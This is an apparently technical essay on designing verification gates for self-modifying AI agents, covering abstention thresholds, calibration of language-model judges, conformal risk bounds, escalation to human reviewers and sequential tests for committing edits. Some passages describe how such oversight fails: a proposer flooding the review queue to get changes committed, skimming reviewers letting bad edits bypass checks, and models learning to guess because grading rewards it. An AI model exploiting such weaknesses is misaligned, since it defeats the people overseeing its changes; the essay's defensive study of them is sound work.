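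The two results are compatible, since Gogulapati deliberately used a simple distance and tested one network on ordinary images. Shin and Kim's gains were also small where the original confidence was already good. They compared two versions of the same network, and the AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points in the version with worse confidence and by 0.08 points in the other. A team with a decent score may gain more from extra labeled cases than from a more sophisticated score.

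### Training a system to abstain

All of these methods start from a finished classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv ended their 2017 paper by describing the joint training of the classifier and its abstention rule as the most challenging open question. Two years later they introduced SelectiveNet, a network that learns both together. The objective of this kind of training, as Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, set it out, is to find

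the lowest selective risk R(f, g), subject to coverage φ(g) ≥ c,

where f makes the predictions, g decides which of them to give, and c is the minimum coverage. Errors on rejected cases do not count, so the network can concentrate on the cases it will answer. Without the minimum, it could avoid errors by rejecting nearly everything. Coverage on new data can still differ from c, so developers usually adjust the final threshold on a separate sample. For 80% coverage, they set it so that 20% of that sample falls below it. This fixes the coverage but gives no guarantee about errors, which still requires a bound like the one in Selection with Guaranteed Risk.

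Joint training aims at fewer errors among accepted cases, whereas Fisch and colleagues aim at accurate probabilities for those cases. They train a selector, a second model that decides when to trust the confidence of the first. Their goal is selective calibration:

E[Y | f(X) = α, g(X) = 1] = α.

The event should happen in a fraction α of the accepted cases with a stated confidence of α. Suppose that when a judge reports a confidence of 0.9, it is right about 90% of edits to formulas but only 60% of edits to macros. The selector should learn to abstain on macros, even though most of the judge's predictions about them are right.

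The selector trains on many altered copies of the original data, so that its training includes cases where the first model's confidence is wrong. A coverage requirement again prevents it from rejecting too much. On several image tasks and lung cancer prediction, this reduced calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18–25% compared with ordinary rejection rules. The method is not designed to improve ranking. Judge B in the earlier example is already perfectly calibrated, so rejecting any of its predictions would not improve its calibration.

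### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control also sets a threshold from labeled cases, but it limits the average loss on new cases rather than the selective risk. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) applies the idea to alerts about network attacks. A language model assigns a probability to each possible attack technique, and the system either names one technique or passes the alert to an analyst.

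For example, given 200 labeled alerts and a limit of 5%, the method scores how implausible each alert's true technique is under the model. It sorts the 200 scores and uses the 191st smallest as the threshold. For a new alert, it keeps every technique whose score is no higher than the threshold, and it acts only if exactly one technique remains.

If the new alert comes from the same source as the sample, the score of its true technique is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls above the threshold is at most 10 in 201, or just under 5%. The system can name the wrong technique only if the true one is above the threshold, so the chance of a wrong action is no higher. Conformal risk control extends this reasoning to other losses, provided that moving the threshold in one direction never increases them. For example, the loss could be the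 share of tasks that a committed edit breaks, or zero if the gate keeps the incumbent.

The 5% is an average over all the samples the user might have drawn. Selection with Guaranteed Risk gives a stronger assurance, a high probability that the threshold in use is safe. Li tested six language models on three datasets with four limits, using five random data splits each time. In 65 of the 72 combinations, the rate of wrong actions stayed within the limit on all five splits. In the other seven, the rate exceeded the limit on at least one split, although the average was often below it.

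The 5% is also a share of all alerts, including those the system doesn't act on. If the system acts on only 4% of alerts, every action could be wrong without exceeding the limit. A gate that commits few of its proposals can have the same problem. The strict gate described earlier made 0.9 false commits per 100 proposals, well within a 5% limit on all proposals, but 13% of its commits were false.

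### Guarantees about how often a system acts

A system that never acts satisfies any limit on wrong actions. Li saw this in one training run of a conventional classifier, which met its limit without handling any alerts, although 20 retrainings did not clearly reproduce the result. Counting more outcomes as correct, such as any technique from the right broad category, also lowers the reported risk. The equivalent for a gate would be to count any edit that causes no crash as good. Li proves that neither approach eliminates the classifier's original errors. Each one remains a wrong action, becomes a case left to a person, or is hidden by the looser definition.

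Recent work therefore combines a limit on risk with a minimum action rate. If at most 5% of all cases lead to a wrong action and the system acts on at least 80%, then at least 75% of cases get a correct action, and at most 5/80, or 6.25%, of the actions are wrong. Checking the action rate requires no labels. If a system acts on 850 of 1,000 new cases, Li's formula gives a lower bound of 81% on its long-run action rate, with 95% confidence.

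Li's two guarantees are of different kinds, since the limit on risk is an average and the minimum action rate holds with a stated probability. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, put everything under a single probability. Their method checks a fixed list of candidate settings on labeled cases and keeps those that pass two tests:

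- **Risk:** With a limit of 5%, each accepted error scores +0.95, each accepted right answer scores −0.05, and each abstention scores 0. If the true average is below zero, the selective risk is below 5%. For example, 3 errors and 97 right answers add up to −2. The method requires an upper bound on the average, not just the average itself, to be at or below zero.
- **Action:** A lower bound on the share of accepted cases must reach the required minimum.

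The method chooses the passing setting with the highest guaranteed utility, which accounts for the value of accepted cases and the penalty for abstentions. If none passes, it reports that no setting is feasible. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it guaranteed an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than an older type of bound did. The older bound did better on another collection, ADE20K.

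For a gate on self-modification, both commits and rejections should count toward the minimum number of decisions. If only 10 of 100 proposals are real improvements, a gate that must commit 20 will make at least 10 false commits.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Yu and Liu's guarantee requires at least

32 ln(32m/δ) / π

labeled cases, where m is the number of settings and π is the minimum acceptance rate. With 35 settings, δ = 0.05 and a minimum of 10%, that is about 3,200. A labeled case for a gate is a past proposal whose true effect somebody has established with long tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run had only 80 rounds. A developer would have to pool proposals from many runs, agents and kinds of task, and those may not resemble the next proposal.

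### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labeled sample. Suppose a gate's accepted predictions are wrong 2% of the time for routine edits and 30% of the time for unusual ones. If 5% of the accepted edits are unusual, the overall error rate is 3.4%. If the proposer runs out of routine edits and the unusual share rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 13.2%, even though the judge and the threshold have not changed.

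Rabanser and Papernot observed this kind of decline on photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage, and on cancer images from a hospital that was not in the training data. As the images changed more, performance fell further below the best possible curve. The networks gave wrong answers with high confidence, so abstaining removed fewer errors. Yu and Liu state that their theory doesn't cover such changes.

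One response is to make the score more robust. Fisch and colleagues do this by simulating changes, and Shin and Kim's method helped most on natural changes, such as drawings of familiar objects. But Fisch and colleagues say success on new kinds of change is not assured. A better score also does not restore a guarantee that came from old data.

A more direct response is to keep collecting labeled cases and recalculate the bound. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does this over a window of recent cases. It bounds the selective risk by dividing an upper bound on accepted errors, as a share of all cases, by a lower bound on the acceptance rate. If these are 2% and 50%, the selective risk is at most 4%. Like sequential tests, the bounds remain valid however often an operator checks them.

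This works only if labels arrive faster than the cases change. An agent that commits one edit a week would need more than a year of its own commits to collect even the 59 error-free cases required for a 5% guarantee, and the agent would have changed a lot by then. For such a system, an old threshold is at best a reasonable starting point, and the gate should abstain more on proposals unlike those in the sample.

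### When errors fall on one group

A small group can have a high error rate even when the overall error rate stays within its limit. Lenders and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues showing that abstention can improve overall accuracy while harming some demographic groups. The following example shows how this can happen when a classifier reads scans from two groups of patients.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
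|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate without abstention | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Patients who get an answer | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| Errors among those answers | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Error rate with abstention | 3% | 25% | 4.5% |

Abstention brings the overall error rate below 5% but raises group B's from 20% to 25%, because the classifier assigns higher confidence to its errors on these patients than to many of its correct answers. The gap between the groups grows from 10 to 22 percentage points. The same problem could occur in a gate if its judge were overconfident about edits that affect a minority of users, such as people whose spreadsheets are in a less common language.

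A separate limit for each group would reveal the problem, but it needs enough labeled cases from each. The 60 answers in group B could barely support a 5% guarantee, and only if none of them were wrong. Meeting the limit would probably also mean abstaining more often on group B. Whether that helps these patients depends on how quickly and how well a doctor handles the rejected scans. Rabanser and Papernot warn that institutions could deliberately use abstention to turn away people they don't want to serve.

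Other researchers have built fairness into training, with objectives or constraints that account for performance in different groups. Lenders and colleagues instead add apparent unfairness as a second reason to abstain. Their system looks for groups that the classifier may treat unfairly, such as people with the same education whose predicted incomes differ by race. If a new case belongs to such a group, the system compares its prediction with the outcomes of similar people in other groups. It passes confident but apparently unfair predictions to a person, with the reason they seem unfair. In their experiments, this reduced differences between groups in error rates and the share of favorable decisions.

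When a prediction appears unfair and the classifier's confidence in it is low, the system reverses the prediction instead of abstaining. Lenders and colleagues argue that such predictions are probably wrong. A gate should not copy this step, because reversing a doubtful rejection would commit a change without good evidence that it helps.

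## What should happen when a verifier is unsure?

A gate may use one language model to propose changes and another to judge them. If both could detect their own uncertainty, the proposer could drop weak ideas before testing, and the judge could hand off hard cases. Current models' stated confidence is informative, but they still often pick an answer when none is right, and telling them to be cautious has inconsistent effects.

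### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of this on grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to score its versions. A gate can create the same incentive. If rejected proposals carry no penalty, a proposer that learns from its commits will learn to submit every doubtful idea.

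Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t.

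Grading explains why the errors persist, but they begin in the initial training on text. A model can't infer a person's birthday from patterns in that text, as it can a word's spelling. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. The quirks of one company's spreadsheets are similarly hard to infer, so an agent that proposes rules about them without looking at the spreadsheets is probably guessing.

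### How well models know when they are unsure

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unstated weight. Larger models abstained hardly more often than smaller ones. Training two models to reason at length improved their accuracy but cut their rate of correct abstention by 24% on average. These models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

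Those tests used models such as GPT-4o and o1, which much stronger models have since replaced. More recent results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 later models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and requested a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than this guessing baseline. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model of the kind a team might choose to judge every proposal.

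*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that stated confidence changes too little with difficulty. A judge that reports 90% confidence may therefore be right less often on hard edits than on easy ones. Models without reasoning training gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, so a threshold of 0.97 has nearly the same effect as one of 0.96.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in these studies, 1,000 legal questions that ask which rule a cited case supports. When the correct rule was missing from the list, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. Discarding answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong picks, but finding a suitable cutoff requires labeled data.

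This weakness matters for a gate because most proposals may not improve on the current version. A judge that must choose the best of three edits will probably choose one even if all three are useless, so the current version should always be among the options. Judging prose is harder still. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), every language model judge tested on prose without a reference answer performed close to chance but was still confident.

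Training can help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first teaches a model to use a wide range of confidence levels, then applies reinforcement learning. It reports better calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues trained a verifier that compares two solutions and can recognize when both are wrong in the same way, which a majority vote cannot do.

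### Keeping the threshold out of the prompt

The simplest way to make a judge cautious would be to tell it how sure it must be before answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this with four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the models abstained more at higher thresholds. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

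Moon tested open models in more detail, most of them with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right.

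Applying the threshold in ordinary code gave much better control. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its answer was right, corrected these estimates using labeled questions, and kept only answers above the threshold. The share of answers kept fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the correction did not always transfer. When Moon fitted it on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the system did worse at 0.75 than if it had always abstained.

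Larger models may follow stated thresholds more closely, as the four frontier models partly did. Even so, the judge should return only a score and the gate should apply the threshold, after the scores have been checked on edits like those the gate will handle.

### When accepted cases are worse than rejected ones

A system can also use a second model to check an answer instead of relying on the first model's confidence. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five checkable claims. A verifier then accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim, in which case the prover replies and may change its answer. The system marks an answer as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover never changed its answer.

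They tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert questions.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Share marked high-confidence | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
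| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The 97.6% in the first row is 83 right answers out of 85. By the bound used earlier for thresholds, two errors in 85 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. In a simpler method that also did well, Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 72% of questions, and on those it was right 91.5% of the time. This took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the Sonnet and Haiku pairing. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and accuracy was 96.3% on the 54% of questions where both were confident.

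In the last row, the accepted answers were less accurate than the others. Sedoc and colleagues explain that Haiku could challenge only material it partly recognized, so it tended to accept arguments it could not evaluate. Suppose a gate with such a verifier receives 1,000 proposals, of which 201 are good. At the rates in the table, it commits 310, of which 47 are good, whereas 310 chosen at random would include about 62 good ones. If a person reviews the remaining 690, the proposals they read are better on average than the ones committed without review.

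Reversing the verdicts would not fix this, because the same two models had a 32-point gap in the right direction on GPQA Diamond. Whether their approval is a good or bad sign depends on how hard the cases are, and proposals may get harder as the easy improvements run out. A gate could therefore work at first and later commit the worse proposals, without any visible change in the verdicts.

Measuring the gap requires labeled cases because it is a difference between two accuracies, although Sedoc and colleagues describe a collapsing gap as a warning that requires no known answers. The labeled cases should also cover each kind of edit. With the strongest pairing, 31% of accepted answers to engineering questions were right, compared with 56% of those not accepted. There were only 25 such questions, so this reversal may be due to chance, but if it was real, the overall gap of 28 points would have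 hidden it.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger verifier

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine a weak verifier that uses few resources with a strong one that uses many. The weak verifier gives each response a score w between 0 and 1. The strong verifier, which could be a person, returns a verdict g, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The system can accept a response, reject it, or get the strong verifier's verdict and follow it. A gate can treat a proposed edit the same way.

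Among T responses, let N₀ be the number that the strong verifier would call wrong and N₁ the number it would call right. Kiyani and colleagues define three measures:

- **Type I error:** the number of wrong responses accepted without a strong check, divided by N₀.
- **Type II error:** the number of right responses rejected without a strong check, divided by N₁.
- **Strong-verification frequency:** the number of responses sent to the strong verifier, divided by T.

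The type I error is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, whereas selective risk is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. When most proposals are bad, a large share of commits can be bad even if the type I error is low, as with the lenient gate earlier. A team in that position needs a much lower limit on the type I error.

If the weak scores are calibrated, the best policy has two thresholds, as in the earlier calculation. But a calibrated verifier that gives every edit the same score, like Judge B, saves no work. The savings depend on how often the scores are close to 0 or 1, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

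Their algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, doesn't require calibrated scores because it adjusts both thresholds as it runs. The user sets a limit α on type I error, a limit β on type II error, a step size η, and starting values for the accept threshold τ_A and the reject threshold τ_R. Each response then goes through these steps:

1. The weak verifier scores the response.
2. If the score is above τ_A, the system accepts the response, except that with a small probability q it asks the strong verifier instead. If the score is below τ_R, it rejects the response, with a similar chance of a spot check. If the score is in between, it always asks the strong verifier, so q = 1.
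3. If the strong verifier calls the response wrong, the accept threshold changes: τ_A ← max{τ_R, τ_A + η(1[w > τ_A] − α)/q}.
4. If the strong verifier calls it right, the reject threshold changes: τ_R ← min{τ_A, τ_R + η(β − 1[w < τ_R])/q}.
5. If the strong verifier did not see the response, both thresholds stay where they are.

The term 1[...] is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The max and min stop the thresholds from crossing.

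For example, suppose α is 5%, η is 0.01 and the chance of a spot check, q, is 10%. When a spot check finds a bad edit above the accept threshold, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.95/0.1 = 0.095. A bad edit caught in the middle range lowers it by only 0.0005. Spot checks find only one in ten of the bad edits above the threshold, so dividing by q counts each one found ten times. The increases and decreases balance when one bad edit in 20 scores above the threshold, which is the 5% limit. Without spot checks, the system would have no evidence about its wrong acceptances and could not correct them.

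The guarantee makes no assumptions about the responses, the model that writes them or the weak verifier. Later responses may even depend on earlier verdicts, as they do when an agent modifies itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, the type I error is at most α + Δ, where

Δ = (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN₀) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(N₀q)) + ln(4/δ)/(3N₀q)

and q is the smallest spot-check probability. The same formula with N₁ applies to type II error. With the values in the example and δ = 0.05, 1,000 bad edits guarantee only that the type I error is below 48%. Guaranteeing about 8% takes 100,000 bad edits, far more than most self-improving agents will ever propose. In the experiments with a 5% limit, however, both error rates ended within one percentage point of it.

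The limits are also averages over all responses, so one kind of edit may do much worse than another. A reversed weak verifier could not push type I error above its long-run limit, but the few edits it let through unchecked would still tend to be bad.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, with GPT-4o-mini proposing one digit at a time and a DeepSeek model as the weak verifier. The strong verifier was a program that compared each digit with the solution.

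| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier only | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, the algorithm did almost as well as constant strong checking while using 46% fewer strong checks. It saved less on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, where the weak scores were less decisive. There, it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while strong checking alone reached 63.5% with 2.8.

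The strong verifier had the correct answers in both experiments. For MATH, it was GPT-4o, which compared each solution's final answer with the answer key. A gate has no answer key for a new edit, so its strong verifier might be a long series of tests or an experienced engineer, and either can be wrong. The results show how well the algorithm reproduces a strong verifier's decisions at lower cost, but its decisions can be no better than that verifier's.

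### What to do with an undecided edit

Escalation is one of four ways to handle a case like the spreadsheet edit that won five tasks and lost three.

| Option | Main cost | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | The lost improvement, if the edit is good | The incumbent is failing badly |
| Gather more evidence | Computing time and delay | The verifier lacks the knowledge to judge |
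| Escalate | The stronger verifier's time | That verifier is overloaded |
| Narrow the change | New tests for each smaller edit | The parts only work together |

Keeping the current version is usually the right default because it cannot break anything that works now. But if a software update has changed the file format and the agent now fails on most files, even a doubtful repair may be worth trying.

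Gathering enough evidence to detect a small effect can take many tasks. If the edit truly wins five of every eight tasks on which the versions differ, a test at the 5% level needs about 97 such tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the versions differ on eight of every 200 tasks, that means running about 2,400 tasks. The gate must also use a test that accounts for repeated checks of the results.

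When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, new information helps much more than repeating the question. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web, and it abstains and flags the case for human review only if it is still uncertain. A threshold set on labeled cases limits the error rate of the verdicts the judge gives. When questions were repeated in one of Sedoc and colleagues' comparisons, Sonnet 4.6 gave a stable answer to 93% of the GPQA questions and was right on 82.6% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 82.3%.

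Narrowing means committing only the part of a change that has good support. If only one of an edit's three new instructions is in doubt, the proposer can resubmit the other two. It could also restrict a rule to the kind of file it was tested on. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, apply a similar idea to long answers, training models to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable ones. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five factuality benchmarks from 65.6 to 69.1, while training it to abstain from whole answers lowered the score to 30.2. The measure rewards the number of correct claims as well as their accuracy, so it penalizes abstention heavily. A gate loses less by abstaining because the incumbent still works.

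Narrowing a proposed edit can remove a part that made the rest safe. For example, an instruction to skip empty rows might be safe only alongside one that checks for hidden data. The gate therefore has to test the smaller edit as a new candidate. Smaller edits also tend to have smaller effects, which take more tasks to detect.

### When the reviewer cannot keep up

Selective Strong Verification limits both kinds of error but not the number of cases it sends to the strong verifier. It will usually send more when the weak verifier is worse or the proposals are harder. This may be acceptable if the strong verifier is a program, but a person can review only a limited number of cases.

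Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals a day and the gate sends 30 of them to a reviewer, who needs half an hour for each. The reviewer can read about 15 in a working day, so the backlog grows by 15 a day and reaches 300 after 20 working days. By then, the gate may have replaced the incumbent several times, and the test results attached to the older cases no longer apply.

The reviewer may start to skim instead, which is harder to notice. The algorithm treats the strong verifier's verdict as the truth, so it records no wrong acceptances if the reviewer approves everything. Suppose the reviewer reads the uncertain cases carefully but approves the spot checks with barely a look because they have high scores. The spot checks then never raise the accept threshold, while each bad edit caught among the uncertain cases lowers it slightly. More and more edits bypass review even though the recorded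 error rate looks excellent. A team can test for this by occasionally adding known bad edits to the queue.

A stronger model can reduce the load by handling escalated cases first. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tests this arrangement. It doesn't help when the first judge is confidently wrong, because that judge never escalates those cases.

The gate should send reviewers only as many edits as they have time to read, starting with those where a review is most valuable. In the earlier example, a bad change does four times as much harm as a good one does good, and a review reduces the net benefit by 0.2. Reviewing an edit with an 80% chance of being good gains 0.6 over the best decision without a review, while reviewing one with a 30% chance gains only 0.1. If the reviewer has time for only one of them, the gate should keep the incumbent in the second case. An edit that nobody has read by a deadline should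 lapse without a commit. Otherwise, a proposer could get its changes accepted by flooding the queue.

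## How is a single change tested before it is committed?

Most self-improving agents commit a change whenever it raises their score on a small set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this rule greedy acceptance, and SkillOpt is one example of a system that uses it. The rule takes little compute and is easy to program, but it often commits changes that do nothing.

### Why a higher score is weak evidence

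As in the earlier example, a useless line has a 36% chance of winning at least five of eight tasks on which the two versions differ, and the greedy rule commits it whenever it does. With more tasks, ties are rarer, so the chance of committing a useless line rises toward 50%.

Testing on more tasks does make the greedy rule less likely to commit a harmful edit. If an edit wins only 40% of the tasks on which the two versions differ, the rule commits it 17% of the time with eight such tasks and about 3% of the time with 80.

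The average score also doesn't show which tasks changed. An edit that fixes ten tasks and breaks nine raises the score by one task, but it harms users who relied on the nine. Wang and colleagues ran SkillOpt's loop with four open models on five benchmarks and measured what share of the tasks the agent already solved broke after edits the greedy gate accepted. The share ranged from 2.4% on SearchQA (trivia questions with search results) to 45.6% on OfficeQA (business questions).

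### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

A paired comparison runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and counts only those where exactly one of them succeeds. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which is better. The p-value comes from the coin-flip calculation used earlier, called the McNemar test.

Pairing the results by task makes a small improvement much easier to detect. Suppose the incumbent solves 140 of the 200 tasks and the candidate solves the same 140 plus eight more. The paired p-value is 0.4%. If each version had been tested on its own random set of 200 tasks, scores of 70% and 74% would give a p-value of about 19%, because one set might have contained easier tasks.

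Wang and colleagues penalize a candidate for breaking tasks that already work, and their gate also limits the share of those tasks it may break. If a loss counts as much as two wins, the candidate must win more than two-thirds of the differing tasks to come out ahead, so the test compares its record with the results expected from a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time. Nine wins and one loss have a p-value of 1% against a fair coin but 10% against this one. Eight wins and no losses pass either way, at 0.4% and 3.9%.

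This gate broke fewer tasks than the greedy one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and tied in the other. A gate that never commits anything would break no tasks, so the final scores matter more. They were higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Paired counting without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points, so much of the benefit came from looking at individual tasks.

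Two versions can score differently because of random variation between runs. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) therefore evaluates every version twice and sets aside questions on which a version's two results disagree. If each version solves a task half the time, single runs of the two versions differ half the time, but the chance that one version succeeds twice and the other fails twice is only one in eight. If a revision fixes some of the remaining questions and breaks others, the agent gets one session to undo the damage while keeping the fixes. The extra runs double the compute needed for evaluation, and the threshold for accepting a revision is a design choice rather than the result of a significance test.

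Repeated runs can't fix a poor choice of tasks. The coin-flip calculation treats each task whose result changed as an independent flip. If all eight wins come from questions about the same workbook, one peculiarity of that workbook could explain them all, and the evidence would then be closer to one win than to eight.

### The problem with checking early

The McNemar test also requires the gate to fix the number of tasks in advance, which wastes evaluations when the first few tasks already settle the question. If the gate instead checked the p-value as results arrived and stopped once it fell below 5%, each check would give a useless edit another chance to pass by luck. A gate that checked after every task where the old and new versions got different results would commit a useless edit about 10% of the time within the first 20 such tasks, and would eventually commit every useless edit if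 it could continue forever.

Researchers have the same temptation. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas and colleagues argue that statisticians should provide tests that allow this, since decades of disapproval have hardly reduced it.

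### Evidence as a bet

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that allows a gate to check and stop whenever it likes. It works like the money of a gambler who bets against the claim that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each differing task, stakes a fraction λ of the current total on a win for the candidate. If E is the total, and w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, each task changes it as follows:

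E ← E(1 + λ(2w − 1)).

With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the gambler's total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better, it wins at most half of the differing tasks, so the average multiplier is at most 1. A large total is therefore evidence that the candidate is better. Ramdas and Wang (2024) note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that the term "e-process" is only about five years old, although the mathematics is much older.

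The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the key result in 1939. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, then

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If 100 gamblers each start with $1 and stop if they reach $20, their expected combined total never exceeds $100, because the game is at best fair. If more than five of them reached $20 on average, it would. So with α = 0.05, a gate that commits when E reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever committing a given useless candidate, however often it checks. With λ = 0.5, the actual chance is between 3.3% and 5% even with unlimited tasks, because the last win usually takes E somewhat past 20.

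Eight straight wins bring E to 25.6, above the 20 needed to commit, while seven bring it to 17.1. With two losses, eleven wins are enough (21.6), but ten are not (14.4). The order of wins and losses doesn't affect the final value of E, though it can affect when E first reaches 20. The table compares the number of wins needed here with the number needed in a McNemar test at the 5% level, where the number of differing tasks is fixed in advance.

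| Losses | Wins needed, fixed test | Wins needed, e-process with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 |

The test requires extra wins because the gate can stop it at any time, which lets the gate commit a very good candidate after eight differing tasks instead of running a long test to the end.

If the tasks run out before a candidate reaches the threshold, PACE rejects it, although "abstains" would be more accurate. A gate could separate rejection from abstention by placing a second bet on wins for the incumbent. It would reject the candidate if that bet reached 20 and abstain if neither bet did.

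### Why small gains are missed

A candidate can be better than the incumbent and still lose the bet. Because the wins and losses multiply, what matters in the long run is the average logarithm of the multiplier. If the candidate wins a share q of the differing tasks, evidence grows when

q ln 1.5 + (1 − q) ln 0.5 > 0,

which means q > ln 2 / ln 3, or about 63%. The spreadsheet edit that won five tasks and lost three won 62.5%, so even if it kept up that rate, its evidence would slowly shrink. An edit that wins 60% can still reach 20 through an early lucky streak, but this happens less than half the time, even with unlimited tasks.

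A smaller stake detects smaller gains but takes longer to recognize large ones.

| Stake λ | Straight wins needed | Evidence grows if the candidate wins more than | Growth is fastest for a candidate that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 63% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 73% | 90% |

The best stake for a candidate that wins a share q is 2q − 1, but q is unknown. The gate can split the starting dollar between several stakes, because the average of several e-processes is also an e-process, as long as the split is fixed before any results arrive. With half the dollar on a stake of 0.2 and half on 0.5, a commit takes nine straight wins instead of eight, but evidence for a candidate that wins 60% of the time now grows in the long run.

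Small gains still require a lot of testing. For the edit that wins 62.5% of differing tasks, the best stake is 0.25, and E reaches 20 after about 95 differing tasks. The fixed test described earlier needs 97.

### PACE

ZayxShawn tested this gate, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models solved grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each round, a separate model proposed one change to the system prompt. The gate used the same 40 development problems throughout, and ZayxShawn used another 120 audit problems only to measure the true effect of each change. A commit counted as false if accuracy on the audit problems did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

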